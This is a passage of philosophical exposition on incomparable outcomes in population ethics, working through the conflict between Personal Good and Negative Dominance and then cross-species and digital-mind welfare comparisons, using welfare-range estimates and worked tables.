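Personal Good extends the Pareto principle to risky choices, but only a little. It doesn't apply when a choice changes anyone's chance of existing, so it implies nothing about whether existing is better for someone than not existing. It also ranks personal prospects only by stochastic dominance, which both cautious and adventurous people can accept.

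### The two-person proof

A fair coin decides which lives Clara and Paul lead, with Clara's life first in each pair:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect 1 | (a, b) | (b, a) |
| Prospect 2 | (a⁺, a) | (b, b) |

1. The outcomes (a, a) and (a, b) differ only in Paul's life, and (a, a) and (b, a) differ only in Clara's. By Incomparability Transmission, (a, a) is incomparable with both outcomes of Prospect 1. So is (b, b), for the same reason.
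2. By Small Improvements, we can slightly change one life in (a, a) and leave it incomparable with both outcomes of Prospect 1. Suppose that raising Clara's income does this, which gives (a⁺, a).
3. No outcome of Prospect 2 is now better than any outcome of Prospect 1. By Negative Dominance, Prospect 2 is not better than Prospect 1.
4. Prospect 1 gives each person an even chance of a and b. Prospect 2 gives Paul the same chances and Clara an even chance of a⁺ and b. By Personal Good, Prospect 2 is better than Prospect 1.

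If only a slight worsening of (a, a) works at step 2, Personal Good implies that Prospect 1 is better instead, which also contradicts Negative Dominance. Either way, a and b cannot be incomparable if all the principles are true.

We can see how the principles come apart by giving the lives some numbers. Suppose that one utility function gives a the value 3 and b the value 1, that another reverses these values, and that the extra income adds 0.5 on both. Adding up the two people's lives gives:

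| | Function that favors art | Function that favors banking |
|---|---|---|
| (a, b) or (b, a) | 4 | 4 |
| (a⁺, a) | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| (b, b) | 2 | 6 |
| Prospect 1, on average | 4 | 4 |
| Prospect 2, on average | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Neither outcome of Prospect 2 scores higher than any outcome of Prospect 1 on both functions, but Prospect 2 has the higher average on both. So anyone who represents betterness by this set of utilities accepts Personal Good here and violates Negative Dominance.

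The proof doesn't use averages, Independence or neutrality toward risk. Lederman's theory gave up Independence, which allowed Mira to decline the Hard Game, but giving it up doesn't help here. Lederman proved that Negative Dominance is consistent with the rest of that theory, but Tarsney and colleagues point out that his proof assumed no gaps within a single good. In the present case, this would mean no gaps between the lives a single person might lead.

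Treating a gap as neutral produces cycles here, just as it did with gambles, so we cannot avoid the conflict by ranking (a⁺, a) above (a, b) simply because Clara gains from the change and Paul's new life is no worse than his old one. With three people, the outcomes (a⁺, b, a), (a, a⁺, b) and (b, a, a⁺) form such a cycle. The first is better than the second for one person and worse for nobody, and the same is true of the second compared with the third and the third compared with the first.

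In 2020 Jacob Nebel used a similar example to reject the person-affecting restriction, the claim that one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone. He compared (a, b) with (b⁺, a⁺), where b⁺ is a slightly improved banker's life. If it doesn't matter who leads which life, (b⁺, a⁺) is exactly as good as (a⁺, b⁺), which is better than (a, b) for both people. But (b⁺, a⁺) is not better than (a, b) for either of them. Tarsney and colleagues agree that we should give up the restriction, but their own puzzle would remain because it relies only on Incomparability Transmission. It is hard to see why (a, b) should be better or worse than (a, a) if neither life is better for Paul.

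### When one of the "lives" is non-existence

Some philosophers think that, for the person who lives it, no life is better than, worse than, or exactly as good as never existing. Others think that an outcome with an added person can be neither better nor worse than the outcome without them, nor equally good, whatever we say about that person's interests.

Critical-range utilitarianism is a view of the second kind. It extends critical-level utilitarianism, which subtracts a fixed number, the critical level, from each existing person's welfare and adds up the results. A new life makes the outcome better only if its welfare is above that level. Critical-range utilitarianism uses a range of levels, and ranks one outcome above another only if the first has a higher total at every level in the range.

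The range helps with two well-known problems in population ethics. Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is that for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Gustaf Arrhenius's Sadistic Conclusion is that it can be better to add a few people with bad lives than many with good ones. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 10:

| | Critical level 0 | Critical level 10 |
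|---|---|---|
| 100 people at 50 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| 1,000,000 people at 1 | 1,000,000 | −9,000,000 |
| Adding one person at −20 | −20 | −30 |
| Adding 100 people at 5 | 500 | −500 |

With a single level of 0, the million people at 1 are better than the hundred at 50. With a single level of 10, adding the person at −20 is better than adding the hundred people at 5. With the range, the two options in each pair are incomparable, so the view avoids both conclusions.

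But the two-person proof also applies here. Let a be a life at welfare level 5 and let b be non-existence. Under Prospect 1, exactly one of Clara and Paul will exist, at level 5. Under Prospect 2, both will exist if the coin lands heads, Clara at 6 and Paul at 5, and neither will exist if it lands tails.

| | Critical level 0 | Critical level 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One person at 5 | 5 | −5 |
| Two people, at 6 and 5 | 11 | −9 |
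| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Prospect 1, on average | 5 | −5 |
| Prospect 2, on average | 5.5 | −4.5 |

Each of them has an even chance of existing under either prospect, and Clara will be better off under Prospect 2 if she exists, so Prospect 2 is better according to Personal Good. But this violates Negative Dominance, because neither outcome of Prospect 2 is better than any outcome of Prospect 1. Anyone who objects to ranking an empty world can add the same third person to every outcome. This version of the argument doesn't need Incomparability Transmission, since the outcomes are already incomparable given the critical range.

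Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024), in *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, show that this problem extends beyond a single example. They assume that a set of utility functions represents impersonal betterness, that any two outcomes with the same number of people are comparable, and that Personal Good and a few standard conditions hold. The only theories that meet these assumptions are versions of utilitarianism with one or more critical levels, possibly with extra weight for the worse off. The functions in the set can differ only in the critical level.

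Part of the proof shows why bystanders can't affect a comparison. Let U and V be two populations and W a group of other people. One coin flip yields U and W together on Heads and V alone on Tails. Another yields U alone on Heads and V and W together on Tails. Everyone has the same personal prospect under both flips, so by Personal Good the flips are equally good. Each utility function u therefore satisfies u(U ∪ W) + u(V) = u(U) + u(V ∪ W). This means that adding W to both populations leaves the difference between their values unchanged.

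Adding Negative Dominance shrinks the range to a single critical level. Lederman and colleagues illustrate this with three people who would all have the same welfare if they existed. One prospect gives an even chance that all three exist or only Ann does. The other gives an even chance that Ann exists with Ben or with Cal. In both, Ann is certain to exist and Ben and Cal each have an even chance of existing, so the prospects are equally good. Raising one person's welfare slightly in the first prospect makes it better than the second. By Negative Dominance, one of its outcomes, either all three people or Ann alone, must then be better than an outcome with two people. Adding a person at this level therefore can't always result in incomparability.

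### Groups and exchange rates

Outcomes might be incomparable even if every person's possible lives are completely ranked. In Sen's model, for example, the incomparability comes from the range of exchange rates between people. Others might think there is no exact trade-off between total welfare and equality, or that we can't always weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

To cover these views, Tarsney and colleagues replace Clara and Paul with two groups. A distribution specifies a life for each member of a group. They call two distributions strongly incomparable if switching a group from one to the other leads to an outcome incomparable with the original, however things go for everyone else. The proof then works as before, with distributions A and B in place of the lives a and b.

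Suppose, using Sen's ranges, that a unit of Paul's welfare is worth between 0.5 and 2 units of Clara's. As we saw, a policy that gives Clara 3 units and takes 2 from Paul is then neither better nor worse than doing nothing. Now suppose that a second pair faces the same choice with the same rates. Under Prospect 1, a coin toss determines which pair gets the policy. Under Prospect 2, both pairs get it on Heads, with an extra 0.1 units for Clara, and neither pair gets it on Tails.

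| Worth of Paul's unit | One pair gets it | Both pairs, plus 0.1 | Neither pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −1.9 | 0 |

Clara has a better prospect under Prospect 2 and the other three people have the same chances as before, so Prospect 2 is better according to Personal Good. But Negative Dominance implies that it isn't better, because giving the policy to both pairs or to neither is incomparable with giving it to one. Someone who accepts Sen's ranges must reject one of the two principles. Narrowing the range doesn't help unless it shrinks to a single rate, because the narrower range would still leave some other policy undecided.

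Someone who believes that some outcomes are incomparable might deny that any are *strongly* incomparable, since how everyone else is doing may always matter. An egalitarian, for instance, might hold that a trade-off within one group becomes easier to settle once we know how the rest of the population is doing. But a general interest in equality isn't enough to support this view. One case with the right structure is enough for the argument, and Tarsney and colleagues can't think of a plausible theory with incomparable outcomes that lacks one.

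### From outcomes to prospects

A complete ranking of outcomes might still leave some prospects unranked against each other. Suppose someone ranks outcomes by total welfare but has no settled view of how much risk is worth taking to increase that total. She may then be unable to rank a coin flip between a high and a low total against a guaranteed total in between.

Tarsney and colleagues argue that Personal Good closes most of these gaps if we also accept Transitivity, Stochastic Dominance and Substitution. Substitution says that for any outcome, any large enough group of possible people could make up an equally good outcome on their own. The result covers prospects with finitely many outcomes and fractional probabilities such as ½ or ⅓.

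Take a coin flip that gives ten people a welfare of 8 on Heads and 2 on Tails, and compare it with 4 for all ten whatever happens. Let A be these ten people and B another ten who could exist instead:

| | Flip, Heads | Flip, Tails | Sure thing, Heads | Sure thing, Tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | A at 8 | A at 2 | A at 4 | A at 4 |
| New people on Tails | A at 8 | B at 2 | A at 4 | B at 4 |
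| Everyone moved to Heads | A at 8, B at 2 | Nobody | A at 4, B at 4 | Nobody |

1. If welfare matters in the same way whoever has it, B at 2 is exactly as good as A at 2, and B at 4 is exactly as good as A at 4. By Stochastic Dominance, replacing A with B on Tails makes neither prospect better or worse.
2. Moving B from Tails to Heads leaves each member of B with an even chance of existing, at the same level of welfare as before. By Personal Good, the prospects in the last row are as good as those in the row above.
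3. The prospects in the last row differ only on Heads. So if ten people at 8 and ten at 2 are at least as good as twenty people at 4, the original flip is at least as good as the original sure thing, and vice versa.

Since outcomes are completely ranked, one of these must hold. In general, comparing any two such prospects reduces to comparing two outcomes.

A total utilitarian thinks the twenty people with unequal welfare are better, because their total is 100 and the others' is 80. Given this conclusion, she must prefer the flip, and in general she must be neutral toward risks to the total. With the extra premises, Personal Good ties our attitudes to risk to our views about inequality, though it seemed to leave those attitudes open. A total utilitarian who wants to be cautious about the total has to give up one of these premises. Tarsney and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the argument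 depends more on additional assumptions than the rest does.

### Are lives prior to prospects?

It seems backward to learn from a principle about coin flips whether an artist's life is comparable with a banker's. A prospect's value presumably depends on the value of its outcomes, which depends at least partly on how good the lives in them are. Someone might therefore decide first whether the lives are comparable, and expect principles about prospects to fit that answer.

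Tarsney and colleagues take this worry seriously. But we need not discover facts in the order in which they explain each other, and a principle about prospects can be good evidence about lives if it is more obvious than any direct comparison between lives. The contradiction also remains even if lives have priority. If a and b are incomparable, at least one of the other premises is false, and we still need to know which.

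### Giving up Personal Good

Some egalitarians already reject Personal Good. Suppose one arrangement gives Clara and Paul 1 each if a coin lands Heads and 0 each if it lands Tails, while a second uses the coin to decide which of them gets slightly more than 1 and which gets 0. Personal Good implies that the second is better, since each person's prospect is slightly better. An egalitarian may prefer the first because it guarantees that neither will be worse off than the other.

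This objection is harder to apply to the two-person proof. Personal Good implies that Prospect 2 is better, and Prospect 2 gives Clara and Paul nearly the same life on Heads and exactly the same life on Tails. If equality makes these outcomes better than those of Prospect 1, we can prefer Prospect 2 without violating Negative Dominance. We could restore the conflict by sweetening an outcome of Prospect 1 instead. An egalitarian could then deny that Prospect 1 is better, as Personal Good implies, but she would have to count an artist and a banker as unequal even though neither is worse off.

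A different objection is that people benefit only from the lives they actually lead. On this view, it is compelling that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, but less clear that improving someone's chances is good for her in the same sense. Ralf Bader, who noticed the puzzle independently, told Tarsney and colleagues that he would give up Personal Good.

Tarsney and colleagues find no reason for this choice that comes from incomparability itself, but the debate over Hare's boxes suggests one. Under Prospect 2, Clara gets a⁺ instead of a on Heads, and she gets b on Tails under both prospects, so Prospect 2 is better for her. But Paul gets b on Heads and a on Tails under Prospect 1, and the reverse under Prospect 2. According to Personal Good, this swap makes no difference to him. People who think you may take the plain box deny that a gamble must be exactly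 as good as the same gamble with its prizes swapped when those prizes are incomparable, so they can also deny that Paul's two prospects are equally good.

This reply is vulnerable to Francis and Gustafsson's coin-flip argument, as is taking the plain box. It also doesn't help people like Bader who accept Stochastic Dominance.

### Giving up Negative Dominance

Tarsney and colleagues think rejecting Negative Dominance is the most natural choice for people who believe in incomparability. They suggest a reason that would appeal to an individualist, who cares fundamentally about how things go for each person. When she says it is better for Clara to gain 2 than for Paul to gain 1, she is summarizing facts about two people and the size of their gains. The summary is useful when we know what will happen, but it leaves things out. If we compare prospects only by the overall ranking of their outcomes,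 we may therefore miss that one prospect is better for Clara and no worse for Paul.

This explanation does not apply to the Hard Game, because matchsticks and marbles, unlike Clara and Paul, have no interests. One could therefore reject Negative Dominance for choices that affect several people but keep it for choices that affect only one, in which case Mira may still decline to play.

Johan Gustafsson's version of critical-range utilitarianism takes this route. He holds that a life may be good, bad, neutral or "undistinguished", and that adding an undistinguished life makes an outcome incomparable with the original. His rule for risky choices satisfies Personal Good and violates Negative Dominance, as the averages for Clara and Paul did. He can therefore keep the range that avoids the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions, but he has to accept that one prospect can be better than another even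 when none of its outcomes is better than any of the other's.

Tarsney and colleagues suggest that a weaker principle might make this easier to accept:

- **Supervaluational Negative Dominance:** one prospect is better than another only if, on every admissible completion of personal and impersonal betterness, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second.

A completion is admissible if it satisfies basic constraints such as Transitivity and the Pareto principle. In the two-person case, if a completion ranks the artist's life at least as high as the banker's, (a⁺, a) is better than both outcomes of Prospect 1. If it ranks the banker's life higher, (b, b) is better than both. So every admissible completion ranks some outcome of Prospect 2 above one of Prospect 1, though not always the same outcome, and the weaker principle therefore allows Prospect 2 to be better. Tarsney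 and colleagues conjecture that in finite cases this principle is compatible with all the assumptions that conflict with Negative Dominance.

The weaker principle is most attractive to those who think that apparent gaps are cases of vagueness. They can say that Prospect 2 definitely has some outcome that is better, although it is vague which one. But on their view betterness is already complete, so they don't need to escape the argument. If the gaps are real, no completion is the correct one, and it is less clear why we should consult completions.

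### Where the two principles already conflict

The case for completeness would be stronger if Personal Good and Negative Dominance were otherwise compatible. But when infinitely many outcomes are possible and there is no limit on the size of the population, they conflict even if betterness is complete. Tarsney and colleagues adapt an example by Kacper Kowalczyk. The first three states are:

| | State 1 (chance 1/3) | State 2 (chance 2/9) | State 3 (chance 4/27) |
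|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Persons 2 and 3 | Do not exist | −1 each | 1 each |
| Persons 4 to 7 | Do not exist | Do not exist | −1 each |
| Total welfare | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The pattern continues forever, and each new state is two-thirds as likely as the last and adds a group twice as large. Everyone has a two-thirds chance of a good life if they exist, but the total is always −1. Reversing every sign gives a second prospect, in which everyone has only a one-third chance of a good life but the total is always 1. Personal Good implies that the first prospect is better. A total utilitarian who accepts Negative Dominance must deny this, because every outcome of the first prospect is worse than every outcome of the second.

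So at least one of the principles has exceptions, which might make us less confident in it for finite cases too. Tarsney and colleagues leave open which one to restrict. For a total utilitarian, though, the example seems to count more against Personal Good. Here Personal Good also conflicts with the much safer principle that one prospect is better than another if every one of its outcomes is better than every outcome of the other. Giving up Negative Dominance alone would not remove that conflict, and neither would replacing it with the supervaluational version, which also conflicts with Personal Good in this example.

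Infinite cases provide separate evidence for gaps. William Zame and Luc Lauwers showed that, given fairly weak assumptions, a ranking of infinite outcomes must either be incomplete or have no finite description. Yet the argument about groups also applies to infinite distributions. Suppose one distribution gives welfare 1 to every odd-numbered person and 0 to everyone else, and another does the reverse. The argument rules out strong incomparability between them. If we extend the argument for completeness this far, we may have to accept a ranking that has no finite description.

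## Can welfare be completely compared across very different minds?

The dominance argument depended on Clara being able to lead Paul's life and Paul hers. No human can lead the life of a hen or an octopus. Digital minds, meaning computer systems with interests of their own, may differ from us even more, if they ever exist. In *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, Fischer and Sebo (2023) compare Jeff, who has a paper cut, with several patients who each have a severed artery. If the other patient is a man, Bob, a doctor should treat Bob first. If it is a dog, the dog still plausibly has more at stake than Jeff. If it is a virtual human with a virtual artery, we may have no clear intuition about which patient has more at stake.

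### Why the comparison gets harder

A doctor can ask two people to rate their pain from 1 to 10 or say how much they would pay to be rid of it. Their answers are unreliable, but she can interpret them because her body and history are similar to theirs. A hen cannot answer, so we have to rely on its behavior and physiology.

Browning (2023), in *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, shows that behavioural and physiological signs of welfare can be misleading when compared across species. Mice urinate in a new place to mark it with their scent, while rats do so out of fear. Tethering lowers the stress-hormone response of bulls and raises that of pigs. Prey animals tend to keep quiet when in pain, because a cry would reveal their weakness to predators.

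We may have even less evidence for comparing welfare when digital minds are involved. Fischer and Sebo point out that using any observable proxy for welfare, such as the amount of information a brain can process, means assuming that the welfare states being compared have similar structures, functions and origins. Animals' shared ancestry gives this assumption some support. Software might have states that work differently and have different origins, so the same amount of processing could go with much more feeling, much less, or none.

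Minds may also differ in how intense their experiences can get. Suppose, as Fischer and Sebo do, that an elephant's welfare can range from -0.9 to 0.9 and an ant's from -0.009 to 0.009. If the elephant is 10 percent as badly off as it could be and the ant is 50 percent, their welfare is -0.09 and -0.0045, so the elephant is worse off. But if we gave both animals the same scale, from -1 to 1, they would be at -0.1 and -0.5, and we would conclude that the ant was worse off.

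Differences in speed of thought further complicate the comparison. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect digital minds with humanlike abilities to think at least thousands of times faster than we do. They argue that we should measure duration for such minds in subjective time, not clock time. Suppose a digital mind runs 1,000 times as fast as a human and feels pain a thousandth as intensely. In one day, it experiences 1,000 subjective days of this pain. If we multiply intensity by duration, that is as bad as one day of human pain, but someone who thinks a long mild pain can never be as bad as a short severe one will reject this calculation.

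Finally, one mind may have goods that another lacks. On objective-list theories, welfare consists of several distinct goods, such as pleasure, knowledge, friendship and achievement. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that digital minds could have knowledge and moral virtue beyond the human range. Asking how much of that knowledge or virtue is worth as much as a hen's comfort is like the question Mira faced with marbles and matchsticks, except that Mira has both and can consult her own preferences.

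### Not knowing the rate and there being no rate

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bob Fischer describes a moral weight as a function that converts one unit into another, such as animal well-being into human well-being. Sen used the same kind of exchange rate between people. We may lack such a rate because we have not found it or because none exists.

Browning's main example is a case of ignorance. She once worked with two otters, Paddy and Sneezy. Imagine that we give them crayfish and combine their vocalizations, heart rates and other reactions into a single score. Paddy scores 200 and Sneezy 100. Across all conditions, from the most unpleasant to the most enjoyable, Paddy's scores run from 15 to 350 and Sneezy's from 2 to 180. We can interpret these figures in two ways:

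- **Similar capacity:** the otters can feel equally intense pleasure, but Paddy shows it more. Each score is about 55 percent of the way from that otter's lowest score to its highest, so they enjoy the crayfish about equally.
- **Similar response:** the same score means the same amount of pleasure in both otters. Paddy then enjoys the crayfish twice as much as Sneezy.

The scores fit both interpretations. Browning calls this underdetermination, and she thinks we can resolve it only with other evidence, such as similarities in brain structure or evolutionary history. For example, if several independent indicators all show a larger reaction in Paddy, this suggests she feels more. Still, Browning assumes that Sneezy enjoys his crayfish to some definite degree, even if we never find out what it is.

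If, however, a complete description of both minds left the rate open, there would be a gap that no further research could close. We cannot use the sweetening test to find out which situation we are in, as we saw with the two sealed boxes of unknown weight. Instead, we have to ask whether there is anything we could still discover that would settle the rate.

Whether an exact exchange rate exists also affects how we should choose. If there is one, we can assign probabilities to its possible values, but the average can depend on which unit we hold fixed. Suppose a unit of benefit to a digital mind is equally likely to be worth 0.1 human units or 10. On average it is worth 5.05 human units, which seems to favor the digital mind. But if we measure everything in digital units, a human unit is worth either 10 or 0.1, which also averages 5.05 and seems to favor the human. We therefore need a reason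 to hold one of the units fixed before we take an average. If there is no exact rate, there is no true value to assign probabilities to, and one option is better only if it is better at every rate in the admissible set.

The rate at which we compare welfare across species can also be partly settled. In *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, Lohmar (2025) discusses animals whose lifetime welfare range is less than about a thousandth of ours. He assumes only that we can sometimes say that one range is at least N times as large as another, not that such comparisons could be exact, "even in principle". Suppose the largest possible benefit to one of these animals is worth between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a certain human benefit. If we can add up benefits, then 20,000 such animals have more at stake than the human and 500 have less, but with 5,000 it is unsettled which side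 has more at stake.

### Methods and what they assume

The simplest method gives every individual the same welfare range. Economists call it the zero–one rule because it assigns 0 to each individual's worst state and 1 to its best. This amounts to assuming that everyone has a similar capacity for welfare, as in the first interpretation of the otters. Višak (2022) defends the assumption across species, against the common view that animals with greater cognitive capacities can be better off. According to Faria's review of her book, *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*, one of Višak's arguments is that pleasure evolved to help individuals choose the best of their available options. Since pleasure is relative to those options, animals of different species probably have the same capacity for it.

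This argument seems to leave the size of the range open. An animal that only has to rank its options could do so with faint pleasures as well as with intense ones. Pleasure may therefore differ in maximum intensity between two species even when it has the same function in both.

The best-known estimates that allow ranges to differ come from Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates*, published in 2023. They belong to a project led by Fischer, which is also the basis of his book *Weighing Animal Welfare*. The project assumes hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter for welfare, and counts equal amounts of welfare equally whoever has them. It reached its figures in four steps:

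1. The researchers started from theories about what pleasure and pain are for, such as helping animals to learn or to weigh up their options.
2. They searched the literature for more than 90 traits that might indicate how intense an animal's experiences can be, and combined the results in several models.
3. They adjusted for subjective time using flicker fusion, the speed at which a flashing light starts to look steady. They discounted this adjustment, because they put only about a 40 percent chance on flicker fusion roughly tracking subjective time, even under ideal conditions.
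4. They adjusted for the probability that the animal is sentient at all.

A human's range counts as 1. Here are some of the results:

| Species | Median | From 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |

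The median for chickens concerns how intense their experiences can be at a given time. Humans also live much longer, so the median does not mean that three chickens are worth one human. The interval from 0.002 to 0.869 describes how unsure the researchers are about a quantity they assume exists, so it is not a set of admissible exchange rates like Sen's. Part of its width comes from doubt about whether chickens feel anything.

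A third method uses the number of neurons as a proxy. To get a rate from this number, we also need to know how welfare depends on it. Suppose a human has 400 times as many neurons as a hen. If the welfare range is proportional to the number of neurons, a hen's range is 0.0025 of a human's. If it is proportional to the square root, the hen's range is 0.05, which is 20 times larger. Browning notes that such proxies assume similar response, since they treat a given level of neural complexity as a sign of the same capacity for welfare in every species.

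We can see how much the choice of method matters with an example from Rethink Priorities. Suppose a hen in a conventional cage is half as badly off as a hen can be, and a hen in a cage-free barn is only a quarter as badly off. Moving her to the barn for a year then improves her welfare by a quarter of the negative half of her range. If ranges are symmetrical around zero, we multiply this quarter by the size of her range to find how much healthy human life the move is worth:

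| Method | Hen's range | Value of one year cage-free |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges | 1 | 91 days |
| Rethink Priorities, 95th percentile | 0.869 | 79 days |
| Rethink Priorities, median | 0.332 | 30 days |
| Neurons, square root | 0.05 | 5 days |
| Neurons, proportional | 0.0025 | 5 hours |
| Rethink Priorities, 5th percentile | 0.002 | 4 hours |

Rethink Priorities left a model with equal welfare ranges out of its final estimates, partly because critics might accuse it of favoring animals. It also rejects neuron counts as the sole proxy and describes its own numbers as placeholders. The researchers scored most traits only as present or absent, although many come in degrees, and they find it implausible that bees have a larger range than salmon, as their estimates imply. According to the project's literature review, *The Welfare Range Table*, many of the traits we know least about concern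 emotion. This is a serious limitation for an estimate that assumes hedonism.

A recent essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The acuity problem*, questions whether such traits are evidence of intensity. It imagines a man named Loïc who can feel slight discomfort or agony, but nothing in between. His experiences reach the same extremes as ours, but with far fewer levels. Suppose an ant also has only two levels of pain, and feels mild hunger as strongly as the fear of drowning, so it takes foolish risks for food. A third level would help it, and evolution could add one either between the existing two or above them. Either change would let the ant make finer choices, but only the second would increase the range of intensity it can feel.

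If this is right, the complex decisions an animal can make show how many levels of feeling it has, but not how bad the worst one is. The essay applies this to a choice between helping farmed insects and helping chickens. On one set of cost estimates, someone who maximizes expected value should help the chickens only if their range of feeling is at least about 8.5 times as wide as the insects'. We can't find out whether it is by counting levels. As it stands, though, this is another argument that we don't know how the ranges compare, since an ant's worst pain may still be milder than ours by some exact factor.

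### What is different about digital minds

The range of possibilities is much wider with digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom argue that some could be "super-beneficiaries", which get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. One reason is that evolution may have limited our pleasures more than our pains. A fire can end all of an animal's chances of reproducing within moments, but no single meal improves them nearly as much, so intense pain was probably more useful than equally intense pleasure. Engineers would not have to copy this asymmetry, and might create pleasures beyond anything a human can feel.

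Preferences raise a more basic problem. We could give a digital mind a preference that there be at least fourteen stars, which is already satisfied. To find out how much this benefits it, we need to compare the strength of that preference with that of ours. But as we saw, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not fix the unit of utility. We could multiply the digital mind's utility function by a million without changing any of its choices, so we could not learn how strong its preferences are compared with anyone else's, even from a complete record of its choices.

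We can add a rule that fixes the unit for comparing welfare, for example by giving everyone's preferences equal weight. Shulman and Bostrom object that a digital thermostat might then count for as much as a person. Such rules also ignore the emotions we usually use to judge how much someone wants something. Alternatively, the weights could reflect what each party would get by bargaining, but this favors the powerful and gives no guidance on how to help those with no bargaining power.

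Experts also disagree about which features of a digital mind would count as welfare. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of experts, found that some think an artificial system could have welfare without subjective experience. Others rejected this, for example because the two seem deeply intertwined in living things. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) raises the possibility of digital minds with strong desires but few or no conscious experiences. If both desires and feelings matter, comparing such a mind with a hen that has vivid feelings and few desires requires an exchange rate between desires and feelings as well as one between the two individuals.

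The survey also asked how many years after the first digital mind it will take for all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of a thousand, a million, a billion or a trillion humans. Answering requires at least a rough exchange rate between the welfare capacities of digital minds and humans, but even a tenfold disagreement about that rate may make little difference to the date if the number of digital minds is growing very fast.

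Unlike animals, AI systems may be able to tell us about their experiences, which Fischer and Sebo see as an advantage. They accept that we have little reason to trust such reports now, but think progress in AI safety and interpretability could change this. Honest reports would help us tell good states from bad ones and rank the states of a single mind, but they would be less useful for finding an exchange rate between minds. If a digital mind truthfully rates its pain at 7 out of 10, we know where the pain lies on that mind's scale, but we still have the problem of the two otters.

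### Is there an exact rate to find?

The best case for a complete ranking begins with hedonism. If every pleasure and pain has a definite intensity and duration, and these are all that matter, then a hen's pain is some exact number of times as bad as ours. Browning compares the scales of different individuals to Celsius and Fahrenheit. Someone with one thermometer of each kind who doesn't know the conversion formula can't tell which of two rooms is warmer, but one of them may well be. On this view, the comparison is hard only because of what we don't know.

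Another argument uses a long series of minds that starts with a human and ends with a digital mind, each only slightly different from the one before. Two neighbors are so alike that there must surely be an exact rate for comparing their welfare. Multiplying the rates along the series gives an exact rate between the human and the digital mind.

However, the result is exact only if every step is. Suppose the rate between neighbors is settled only to within about 1 percent. This would hardly matter when comparing neighbors, but over 231 steps it compounds to a factor of about 10 (1.01^231 ≈ 10), so a unit of the last mind's welfare could be worth anything from 0.1 to 10 units of the first's. Comparisons can therefore be nearly exact between similar minds but very imprecise between very different ones.

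Fischer and Sebo also argue from past success. Some experts once thought that we could not compare the welfare of two humans, and others that we could not compare different species, but researchers found methods that are good enough for many purposes. So we should be open to the same happening with AI systems. This is a good reason to do the research, as they conclude, but it is weak evidence for completeness, because many of the comparisons they have in mind are imprecise. For example, to decide whether to rescue an elephant or an ant from a fire, we only need to know that the elephant is likely to suffer more.

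An argument for lasting gaps can also start from experience. Fischer and Sebo describe a possibility in which biological minds share one type of experience, digital minds share another, and the two types have no common measure of intensity. Even hedonists would then be unable to completely compare welfare between the two kinds of mind. We have no evidence that experience is like this, nor enough to conclude that all experience shares one scale of intensity.

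Christine Korsgaard defends a more general view, which Fischer and Sebo also discuss. She holds that each species has its own form of life, and that we can judge how well an animal's life is going only by the standards of that form. One elephant can then be better off than another, but not better or worse off than an ant. This seems too strong, since it also prevents us from saying that a dog with a severed artery has more at stake than a man with a paper cut. Someone could reply that the dog stands to lose almost everything that is good by its own standards, while the man stands to lose almost nothing by his. But if we use these proportions to decide whom to help, we are in effect applying the zero–one rule, which gives an exact rate.

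Lohmar's bounded comparisons avoid this problem. They let us treat the dog first without giving a hen's comfort an exact value in units of human achievement. They are most plausible on theories that give weight to several goods or treat preferences as the basis of welfare, because on those theories we can explain why there is no exact rate. For a hedonist, it seems at least as reasonable to believe that an exact rate exists but is unknown. In practice, we should look for evidence that narrows the range on either view. The views differ on whether research could, even in principle, narrow it to a single number.

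### Two humans and two digital minds

The dominance argument challenges even a bounded range. Tarsney and colleagues treat lives as interchangeable for convenience, but note that their proofs would also work in a more detailed framework. The following example drops that assumption by adapting their argument to different kinds of minds. The minds and numbers are added here.

Clara and Paul are human, and Dot and Dex are digital minds. All four exist whatever happens. A unit of benefit is worth the same to either human, and a unit is worth the same to either digital mind. But a digital unit is worth anything from 0.1 to 10 human units, and no rate in this range is the correct one. A fair coin decides who benefits:

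| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect 1 | Clara gets 1, Dot gets 1 | Paul gets 1, Dex gets 1 |
| Prospect 2 | Clara gets 1.1, Paul gets 1 | Dot gets 1, Dex gets 1 |

Let r be the number of human units that a digital unit is worth. Both results of Prospect 1 are worth 1 + r. Prospect 2 is worth 2.1 on Heads and 2r on Tails, so its average is 1.05 + r.

| Rate | Prospect 1, either way | Prospect 2, Heads | Prospect 2, Tails | Prospect 2, average |
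|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.1 | 2 | 2.05 |
| 10 | 11 | 2.1 | 20 | 11.05 |

Prospect 2 has the higher average at every rate. It is also better by Personal Good, which doesn't rely on averages. Paul, Dot and Dex each have an even chance of one unit under either prospect, but Clara has an even chance of 1.1 under Prospect 2 and only 1 under Prospect 1.

But neither of its outcomes is better than an outcome of Prospect 1. If the coin lands Heads, Prospect 2 benefits both humans, and if r is more than 1.1, this is worse than benefiting one of each kind. If it lands Tails, Prospect 2 benefits both digital minds, and if r is less than 1, this is worse than benefiting one of each kind. So by Negative Dominance, Prospect 2 is not better than Prospect 1.

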